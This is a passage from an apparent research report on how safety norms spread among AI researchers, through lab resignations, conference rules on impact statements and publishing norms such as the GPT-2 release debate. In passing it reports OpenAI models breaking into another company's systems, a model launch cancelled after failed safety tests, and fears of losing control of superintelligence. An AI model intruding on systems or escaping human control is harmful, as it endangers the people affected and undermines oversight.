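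A resignation is weaker evidence of alarm if the engineer has already sold enough stock to retire, because people in that position leave for all sorts of reasons and some may present their exit as a matter of conscience. If 1% of the unalarmed engineers would do so, the figure drops to 68%. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes internet users who made this complaint about a recent resignation. One wanted everybody who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold, which seems fair. Once a company's shares trade publicly, more of its staff can afford to leave, so a run of resignations after the listing would be weaker evidence of new alarm than the same run before it.

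Even a very costly signal shows only that someone is sincere. People have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

### Leaving, complaining and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes her put off leaving and give voice more time. Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the customers who would have complained the loudest had switched to lorries, and that losing their business did little harm to the railways, which could count on public money.

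The option to leave also strengthens objections raised inside a company, because a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who might resign. An engineer who resigns publicly loses that leverage but reaches a wider audience.

Many departures involve no public warning. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam; its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Colleagues can see from such a list that people are leaving, but not why. Even those who explain their departures give different reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with the severe risks discussed here.

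| Person | Public act | What it cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in May 2023 | His post there, at the age of 75 | He and hundreds of others signed the extinction statement that month |
| Yoshua Bengio | Began warning of severe risks in 2023 | No job, but his confidence in his life's work | He turned to safety research and later founded a non-profit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit terms | Equity worth about $1.7 million, as he then expected | OpenAI dropped the terms, and he kept the equity |
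| Jan Leike | Left OpenAI in May 2024 | Joint leadership of a large safety team | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | Equity that would have vested in two months | Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him |
| David Robinson | Left OpenAI by early October 2026 | A senior post after three and a half years | OpenAI described safety work already under way |

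### Two professors change their minds

Hinton and Bengio did much of the research that modern AI is based on. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner. Bengio, who had no company to leave, signed the pause letter in March 2023. That May, Fortune (2023) reported that he called the competition between technology companies "unhealthy".

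In an open letter published in Transformer in October 2026, Bengio admitted that he had played down his colleagues' arguments for years because he could not face the idea that his work might do harm (Bengio, 2026). He blames motivated reasoning, which means believing what one needs to believe, and says that ChatGPT changed his mind.

By their own accounts, these two researchers were influenced more by what they saw the technology do than by anyone's example. Bengio had heard the warnings and set them aside. Their accounts are some evidence against the idea that concern spreads mainly from person to person, at least among people too eminent to need their colleagues' approval. But people can misjudge what changed their minds, and a decade of argument may have prepared Bengio to see ChatGPT as he did.

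### The price of criticising OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

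The news site Vox made the terms public that month. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is still a strong signal because when he refused, he didn't know he would keep it.

Terms that require departing employees to keep quiet do more damage than the number of people they silence would suggest. When everyone who leaves is bound by them, an engineer who sees a colleague go without comment can't tell whether the colleague was frightened or bored. Without the terms, silence is a little more informative and speaking is easier. Each warning is then slightly weaker evidence of alarm, but colleagues hear many more of them.

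Kokotajlo's departure has the clearest link to a change in company policy of any in the table. The change made it easier for people to follow the speaking norm after leaving, but did not affect how OpenAI tested its models or how fast it built them. Press exposure probably contributed as much to the change as his refusal did.

Leike resigned in the same month over how OpenAI treated safety work. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left a few days before him, had led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as saying that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. It dissolved the team after the two men left and set up a board safety committee later that month, but it did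 not adopt the priorities Leike wanted.

### A hundred million views

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had signed the July 2026 staff statement. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

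Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, which could have given him a motive to attack a rival, but he criticised both companies in the same post. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared what the race would lead it to do. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was frightened, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had already cut corners.

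The public paid far more attention to him than to people who had left earlier. Lichtenberg reports over 100 million views of his post within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. The resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. Sharma seems not to have been seeking an audience; he says in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he only wanted to say goodbye honestly. These figures count views, not people, and cover different lengths of time, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

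Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a Labour MP in Britain had proposed banning out-of-control AI development. Lichtenberg attributes this response to a change in the audience. Polls in February and March 2026 had shown Americans turning against new data centres, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. He adds that a post can also spread because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true. Financial sacrifice and fame don't explain why Coxon drew a stronger response than earlier figures, since Kokotajlo expected to lose a fortune and Hinton was much more famous.

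### What colleagues did

The replies from inside the companies matter more to the spread of norms among researchers than the views. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, also backed Coxon's account.

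Hubinger said this under his own name, while still employed at Anthropic and weeks before the company planned to sell shares. Engineers there could see that a senior colleague had publicly disagreed with the company and kept his job, and a norm that permits speaking out depends on that kind of evidence. Outsiders found his post harder to interpret, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took it for either a blunder or clever marketing. Because Hubinger stayed, he could not rule out the marketing explanation as Coxon had by leaving.

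Joe Benton provides the most direct evidence that one researcher's departure led another to speak. Lichtenberg counts him among the Anthropic staff who endorsed Coxon, but he had left the company's safety team about two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he had meant to write about his decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Coxon affected when Benton spoke, and perhaps how bluntly, but didn't cause him to leave.

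Robinson resigned less than a month after Coxon. He had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he agreed with others who had left that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, but he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems do. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one mistake from becoming a disaster.

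The social scientist J. Nathan Matias (2026) found Robinson's resignation alarming because Robinson was one of the most pragmatic people he knew. He wrote that people should take notice when such a man gives up on fixing a problem from inside. The signalling argument about money also applies to temperament, since a resignation is more informative when it comes from someone who would normally have stayed.

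These departures may not be why executives became more cautious. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) covers Robinson's exit and also reports that by early October Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Altman had backed him, and OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed its safety tests. But the cancellation came days before Robinson's essay, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that summer, which would have alarmed executives even if nobody had resigned.

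Events in the same weeks probably made staff more cautious. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers it said had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam, who had left in July, objected that nobody could judge whether such a drastic step was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. Bot Mutiny notes that the press reported no connection between these departures and Robinson's resignation. Still, engineers who can't tell what is forbidden may avoid anything that comes close.

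### No study of the effect on researchers

No published study appears to have measured how a resignation affects other researchers' beliefs or behaviour, and view counts are a poor measure even of the effect on the public. The closest thing to a test comes from the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and October 2023, which happened to fall before and after Hinton left Google. The median risk estimate was the same in both. A median can stay the same even when many individual estimates change, so Hinton may still have persuaded some published researchers.

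A better test would use a survey that was already under way when somebody resigned. Researchers who answered the day before should be much like those who answered the day after, so a jump in the answers would probably be due to the news. The most useful question would be whether colleagues would respect someone who spoke out, since that belief could change even if nobody's estimate of the risk did.

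### Whom departures remove

As in Hirschman's railway example, the people who leave an AI company over safety are likely to be the ones who would have objected first if they had stayed.

A resignation in protest can stop objections from spreading within a company. Suppose 100 engineers at a hypothetical company have different thresholds for objecting to a risky project. Five will object whatever the others do, ten need to see 5 objectors, 25 need 12, and the remaining 60 need 30. The five bring in the ten, those 15 bring in the 25, and those 40 bring in everybody else. But if one of the first five resigns instead, only four objectors are left, so the ten keep quiet, and so do the other 85.

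But this assumes that she stops counting as an objector when she resigns. If the ten still treat her public warning as a colleague's objection, they count five, and eventually all 99 remaining engineers object. The ten need to count her only until they object themselves, because the 14 objectors then at the company are enough for the next group to join. In this model, resigning helps if her warning influences hesitant colleagues more than her staying would have, and hurts if it influences them less. A quiet exit almost certainly hurts. So does a slow reaction from colleagues, since the company will hire a replacement, who will probably take the job knowing why it was vacant.

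OpenAI's history fits the pessimistic version fairly well. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI from about 30 to 16. The Next Web reports that the Superalignment team also disappeared after Leike and Sutskever left, as did the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned that October. When a team closes, worried people lose a place to find one another. It isn't clear that the resignations caused the closures, however. OpenAI disbanded a later team, Mission Alignment, while its leader was still at the company, and people may have left because they saw their teams losing influence.

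Some of those who left stayed in the industry, including Leike and John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. Moves like theirs take early objectors from one company and concentrate them at another, which may partly explain why a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement.

### Bengio's appeal, and the case for staying

In an October 2026 letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", Bengio told those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks none of them is prepared to build frontier AI safely. He acknowledges that he has an interest, since LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, has more than $200 million from the Canadian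 and German governments and needs staff.

Bengio grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Those who stay add that somebody else would take their place if they left. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will do the work if they stop, but they may take part in an enormous harm if they carry on. Amodei applies the same reasoning to whole companies. 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told CNN the wrong people would end up in control of the technology if Anthropic went too slowly. The article also reports Coxon's reply that you shouldn't join a race even if it is inevitable, and that Anthropic had done much to start the latest one because it believed it couldn't be avoided.

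The strength of the replacement argument depends on the job. If Coxon's successor is equally skilled, Anthropic trains its models about as fast as before, and the resignation changes little beyond giving a warning. The argument is much stronger for people who can stop a release. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests only because someone there had run them properly. Bengio directs his advice mainly at safety staff, but it therefore seems sounder for engineers who make models more capable.

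Staying can also fail, as Hirschman observed of officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters whose objections were predictable, listened politely and felt better for having heard the other side. A safety researcher can become one too if her managers are sure she will never leave. Robinson's description of his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices suggests that conscientious staff are not enough.

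People can also leave and come back. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, then left and spent years building organisations that test models. The day after Coxon's announcement, he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, while saying publicly that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves. Few researchers will ever be offered a board seat, but his return shows that leaving a company need not end someone's influence on it.

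### Those who did not move

A list of converts gives a lopsided picture because researchers who keep their views rarely make the news. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. LeCun knew both men well and had seen the same progress, but in 2023, while at Meta, he dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as ridiculous. He had no reason to doubt Hinton's sincerity but thought he was wrong, so a costly signal could not persuade him. When LeCun left Meta in late 2025, it was to pursue a kind of AI that he considered more promising than language models.

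Other people stay despite their worries. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. He gives no number, and some of them may be arguing hard inside the company. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon gave *Time* a bleaker explanation of why his colleagues stayed. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

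Many people may be alarmed even if few resign. In the example at the start of this section, 95% of the alarmed engineers never resign, so learning that an engineer has stayed lowers the chance that she is alarmed only from 30% to 29%. Her colleagues, who see her at work every day, may well treat her staying as much stronger evidence that she is not alarmed.

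## Conference rules on ethics and safety

Since 2020, some of the largest machine learning conferences have required researchers submitting papers to answer questions about the harms their work might do. These researchers therefore leave a clearer record of their attitudes than engineers who simply stay in their jobs. Their answers are the main evidence on the disclosure norm, under which researchers state the foreseeable harms of their work. The answers are less informative about frontier companies, which mostly describe their strongest models in their own reports.

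### From rule to norm

A rule can become a norm through habit. Someone who has written an impact statement for every paper may go on writing them after the rule is gone, and a doctoral student who starts under the rule may come to see the statement as a normal part of a paper. Because researchers run these conferences, an author may also take a new requirement as a sign that her colleagues think papers should discuss harms. Reviewers can mark down papers that ignore the rule, which gives even indifferent authors a reason to comply.

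Requiring authors to describe the harms of their work makes it harder to tell who cares about those harms. Suppose 30% of authors would describe them without a rule. A reader who finds such a description then knows that the author chose to write it. Once every paper must include one, readers may have no way to tell which 30% would have been written anyway. An author who reads a dozen bland statements may even conclude that nobody cares, when many do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research, with authors writing them only to avoid rejection.

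### The statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received over 9,000 submissions and required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues to make such discussions part of peer review. Researchers with very theoretical papers could simply write that the section did not apply.

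*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers had opted out, and the average statement was seven sentences long.

| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
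| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All subjects | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The disclosure norm covers only foreseeable harms, so opting out does not always breach it. A mathematician who proves a bound on how fast an algorithm converges may not foresee any harm. More surprisingly, three quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though the organisers had told their authors they could skip it.

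The statements appear to give more attention to positive consequences than to negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, though they call this a crude measure. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme and also found that some authors left out negative consequences or said there were none. The most common themes were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment and interpretability (10% each) and labour (6%).

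The statements rarely mentioned severe risks. The word "safety" appeared 202 times in the whole collection, so at most 11% of the statements used it, and the word can refer to the safety of a warehouse robot as well as to preventing a catastrophe. AI Impacts found fear of extinction when it asked authors about it, but authors seldom raised it when they could choose which harms to discuss.

The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. Several of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and few university groups could assign people to such a task. Other authors, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

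### An hour or two of work

The best evidence on how authors regarded the requirement is a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some who supported the requirement said that thinking about the impact was the most valuable part, and 16% had asked for outside help. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, other reactions included nonchalance and a sense of burden. With only 50 respondents, a figure near one half could be off by about 14 percentage points, even if they were a random sample.

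A statement written quickly can be sincere, since an author can list the obvious misuses of a face-recognition method in twenty minutes. But NeurIPS gave authors almost no reason to spend longer. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared the new rule with ethics boards for research on human subjects and with the impact sections of grant applications. Ashurst and colleagues list possible bad outcomes, including poor statements, trivialised ethics, a false sense of security and a polarised community. The 2020 statements gave evidence of the first two, but detecting the others would require surveys.

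The cheerful tone is probably due in part to grant applications, which have long asked scientists to describe the broader impact of their work. Funders want to hear about benefits, and some authors probably thought NeurIPS did too.

### When the section became optional

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. From 2021, authors instead completed a checklist on good research practice, including whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. NeurIPS still encouraged this discussion, but authors could put it anywhere in the paper, and leaving it out was not grounds for rejection.

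This was close to a natural experiment. If authors had internalised the disclosure norm, most would probably have kept describing harms. Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9%), compared with 90% of papers the year before.

The fall was probably real, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues checked twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact in any of them. If a fifth of the 1,566 had contained one, a check of twelve would still have found none about 7% of the time. The true share would then be 46%, still only about half the 2020 figure. The count of 768 papers with a match is also likely to be too high for a strict comparison, because some of them said only that theoretical work has no impact on society, which Ashurst and colleagues might well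 have counted as opting out.

The rules on length had also changed. In 2020 the statement did not count towards the page limit, but in 2021 it did. Authors got an extra page to make up for this, but they could use it for another experiment instead. The change may therefore explain some of the fall, though a strong norm should survive such a small disincentive.

The result counts against internalisation, but it does not rule out a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. People follow such a norm only if they expect others to, and NeurIPS had announced the change to everyone at once, so each author knew that the others had heard it. An author willing to describe the harms of her work if her colleagues did the same now had good reason to think they wouldn't. One year is also a short time to form a habit.

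A third of papers still discussed impact, which may be because researchers believed it mattered, but may also be because of the encouragement and the checklist. The discussions were often thin. In a random sample of 231, Liu and colleagues found that 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm and only five papers had put one into practice. Authors frequently passed responsibility to the people who would use the method, to their whole subfield or to future research.

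NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its review process, and it could use the same method to test what leads authors to disclose harms. The organisers could require an impact section from a random half of authors for three years, make it optional for everyone in the fourth, and see whether the authors who had been required to write one still wrote more about harms than the rest. They could also tell some authors how many of their colleagues support disclosure, to find out whether authors avoid disclosing harms because they expect few others to do it.

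### What ethics reviewers asked for

Since 2020, ordinary reviewers at NeurIPS have been able to flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it and suggest changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the conference could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

They read all 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least part of the advice. The organisers only checked whether authors had followed the advice when acceptance depended on it.

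One exchange shows the difference between what researchers do and what they think they ought to do. A paper had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures that its creators had withdrawn. When an ethics reviewer objected, the researchers said they had used it only because an earlier paper had, and promised to replace it. Their choice had rested on an empirical expectation, a belief about what other researchers do, and they abandoned it once they were told it was wrong.

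Some ethics reviewers also complained when a paper didn't discuss harms. One wrote that the authors had "largely ignored" the negative implications of their work even though the call for papers had asked about them. The discussion was optional, so such complaints are evidence of a normative expectation. But people now nominate themselves as ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, and those who volunteer probably care about disclosure more than most authors do.

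### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS now has a Code of Ethics and still uses a checklist. ICML, another of the largest conferences, asked authors in 2023 whether they had discussed negative impacts. Its 2024 rules mentioned an impact statement, and in 2026 ICML requires one in every main-track paper.

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section on impact | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
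| Counts towards the page limit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easiest way to comply | Write "not applicable" | Answer "no" on the checklist | Answer "no" or "N/A" on the checklist | Copy a stock statement |

NeurIPS (2026) sets out its code of ethics in a handbook for authors and reviewers. The conference refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It asks authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, including through side effects and misuse. Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use (use for harm as well as good) should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The NeurIPS code has no rule about testing models for dangerous abilities and does not mention people losing control of an AI system.

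The NeurIPS handbook's firmest rule on disclosure concerns dual use. It lists a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method" as an example of a clear ethics concern, for which the conference may ask for a revision or reject the paper. But NeurIPS also tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection, so an author could reasonably conclude that only the most obvious omissions matter.

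The checklist can still get authors to think. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, a November 2026 paper on how randomness in a language model's output affects its success at solving problems, answers "N/A" to the question about impact. The form asks for a justification, and the paper's is that the work releases no new model and could save some computing power, which is a brief but plausible discussion of impact. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues, however, that such a long checklist makes researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy and never reaches the paper's readers.

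ICML provides a two-sentence stock statement, which says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word when the implications are those well established for machine learning in general, although ICML encourages them to consider whether they have more to say. By printing the statement in its call for papers, ICML has told every author that a statement without content is often acceptable, which may signal that the community values disclosure only a little.

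Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the stock statement, though a simple text search of the accepted papers would give one. A high share would mean little among theory papers, but among papers on, say, autonomous hacking agents, it would suggest that authors were treating the statement as a formality.

ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods. It does not require them to deal fully with every risk, such as one that would arise only from a speculative and unforeseeable use of a general-purpose method. This exemption is fair to someone who has improved a standard optimiser. But much of the concern about severe risks involves general-purpose methods that make every model more capable, and their authors can claim the exemption in good faith.

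ICLR's review form has an ethics field, in which "No ethics review needed" is a valid answer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) examined reviews that language models had written on this form. One model, Qwen, filled the field with restatements of ICLR's ethics policy and long arguments that no ethics review was necessary. In 2020, Ashurst and colleagues could treat a statement's length as a rough sign of how much thought its author had given it. Length is no longer useful for this because anyone can now generate four thousand words about ethics in under a minute.

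The main conferences on language technology, ACL and EMNLP, have had a related rule since EMNLP 2022, which requires papers to include a section on their limitations. *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 papers accepted since then, or 0.6%, lacked one, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. So organisers can get almost every author to write a section by requiring it. It is easier, though, to admit a limitation, such as having tested a method only on English, than to admit that the method could do harm, for example by helping a stalker.

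### The price of leaving it out

Conferences do punish authors when they choose to. In March 2026, ICML announced the rejection of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken rules on using language models (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). NeurIPS (2026) said in its June newsletter that it would reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, under its policy on AI-written text.

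By contrast, the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The conference may reject papers that grossly violate its code, but this is rare, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. ICML's rule about language models was easier to enforce, which partly explains the difference. Its reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, and a breach was fairly clear. Whether an author has thought hard enough about harm is a matter of judgement, and a conference that rejected papers for thinking too little about harm would probably get longer statements that were no more honest.

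The 2021 figures are consistent with a small penalty for papers flagged for ethics review. Counting the private reviews, 265 papers went through ethics review, and at most 50 of them, or 19%, were accepted. The acceptance rate for the whole conference was about 26%, assuming it had as many submissions as the year before. But careless papers may attract both low scores and ethics flags, so the gap does not show that the flags caused any rejections.

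Authors who name a serious misuse may be worse off than those who say nothing, because they give reviewers a reason to flag the paper. NeurIPS tries to prevent this by telling reviewers to reward authors who are open about harms. ICML warns that if reviewers later flag a paper, its use of a stock statement will be apparent. Neither measure helps much if reviewers rarely look for ethical problems.

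### Is there a disclosure norm?

Authors probably expect little sincere effort from their colleagues in describing harms, though no survey seems to have measured this. They can read one another's statements, and some NeurIPS reviewers remarked on social media in 2020 on how poor these were. The remarks also imply that some researchers thought authors should do better, since people seldom complain about a task they consider pointless. Others objected to the requirement itself. Researchers therefore appear divided about what authors should do, and authors face almost no penalty for a perfunctory statement.

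Across the field, disclosure is mostly compliance with a formal rule, but it may be closer to a norm in some subfields. At NeurIPS in 2020, statements averaged 265 words in health papers and 166 in computer vision papers, and hardly any applied papers opted out. Researchers who work with hospitals may have learned from doctors to expect questions about harm. They also have more harms to foresee, so longer statements alone do not prove that they hold one another to a higher standard.

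### Counting safety papers

Researchers' choice of topics is another possible sign of changing norms. In the automated count described earlier, the share of safety papers at leading conferences grew about 28-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Conferences' own categories are a poor check on this figure because they combine safety with other subjects. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) lists 535 papers from ICLR 2024 in an area covering fairness, safety and privacy. ICML's "trustworthy machine learning" category covers safety, fairness, privacy, causality, interpretability, reliability and robustness. The meaning of "safety" has also widened, so a paper that counts as safety research today might not have counted in 2019.

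Raw counts of papers are worse still, because the field is growing so quickly. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions to the shared review system for language conferences in May 2026, up from 10,518 in January. A topic that made up a steady 5% of submissions would have grown from about 526 papers to about 854 in four months without becoming more popular.

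Even a rising share of safety papers could have causes other than a norm. Language models became the field's main subject after 2022, and getting a chatbot to break its own rules is a quick, publishable experiment, so some of the growth may be fashion. Grants also raise the share, since a professor with money for safety research will hire students to do it whatever she thinks of the risks. Hiring by AI companies raises it further. If a company recruits 50 safety researchers who each publish three papers a year, conferences could gain up to 150 safety papers a year even if no other author changes topic.

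These explanations predict different patterns. Growth caused by grants should be concentrated among grant recipients, and growth caused by hiring among company authors. A fashion should fade when reviewers tire of it. If a norm is spreading, researchers should also begin to discuss severe risks in papers on other subjects, such as a new training method or a faster chip design, without a grant, a safety job or a checklist to prompt them.

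## Competing norms in the research community

Machine learning researchers already have norms about publishing, and three of these often conflict with safety norms: researchers should share their work openly, whoever publishes first gets the credit, and preventing misuse is somebody else's job. For example, these norms can conflict with a researcher's wish to warn of severe risks in a paper on faster training, or to hold the paper back.

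Openness probably comes closest to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Many machine learning researchers post their papers online for free and release their code. Some also release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. They do this partly because their colleagues do and because reviewers complain about results they can't reproduce. Openness can also make systems safer, because outsiders need to be able to examine a system to find its faults.

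Researchers get credit for publishing an idea first, so they risk losing it if they delay. If a rival group has a 5% chance each month of publishing the same idea, an author who delays her paper for three months to study how people might misuse her method has a 14% chance of losing the credit, and she bears that risk alone. Companies that delay risk losing customers rather than credit.

The third norm is a division of labour, in which researchers make a method work and other people deal with its abuse. This has a reasonable defence, since a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email filter or a bank may have the context to do so. The defence is much weaker if releasing a model gives thousands of people a dangerous ability that nobody can block afterwards.

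### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The lab released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

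Supporters of waiting argued that nobody can take back a published model. If the danger proved small, OpenAI could release the rest later, and in the meantime outside groups could study how well people and software detected the model's text. Critics replied that other researchers couldn't check OpenAI's claims about the model's quality or danger, and that the warning served as publicity. They also thought well-funded groups could rebuild the model anyway, so secrecy would mainly hurt researchers with less money.

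In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. This supported the critics' claim that secrecy wouldn't last. But the copy came six months after OpenAI announced the model, and OpenAI had only been trying to gain time.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He still didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he argued that researchers should make pausing before release an accepted practice before somebody built a model that was. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built open alternatives to OpenAI's next model.

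Since then practice has split. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service in 2020, and in 2023 it kept even the size of GPT-4 secret, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now usually withhold the weights of their strongest models. This also lets them charge for access, so it is weak evidence of a safety norm. Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of powerful models. OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025, after testing how dangerous they could become if somebody retrained them for misuse. At least some companies on both sides of the split therefore still test models before release.

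### Present harms or catastrophe

Researchers who agree that they should prevent harm still disagree about which harms to put first. Those in AI ethics mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by hiring software, while those in AI safety are more concerned with harms that more capable systems might cause, including human extinction.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* summarises the case for putting present harms first as the "distraction argument". The argument is that focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts limited talent, money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised communities. Ethics researchers also ask whose values a system serves, since a model that obeys its maker perfectly can still be unjust. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied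 that it ignored harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers.

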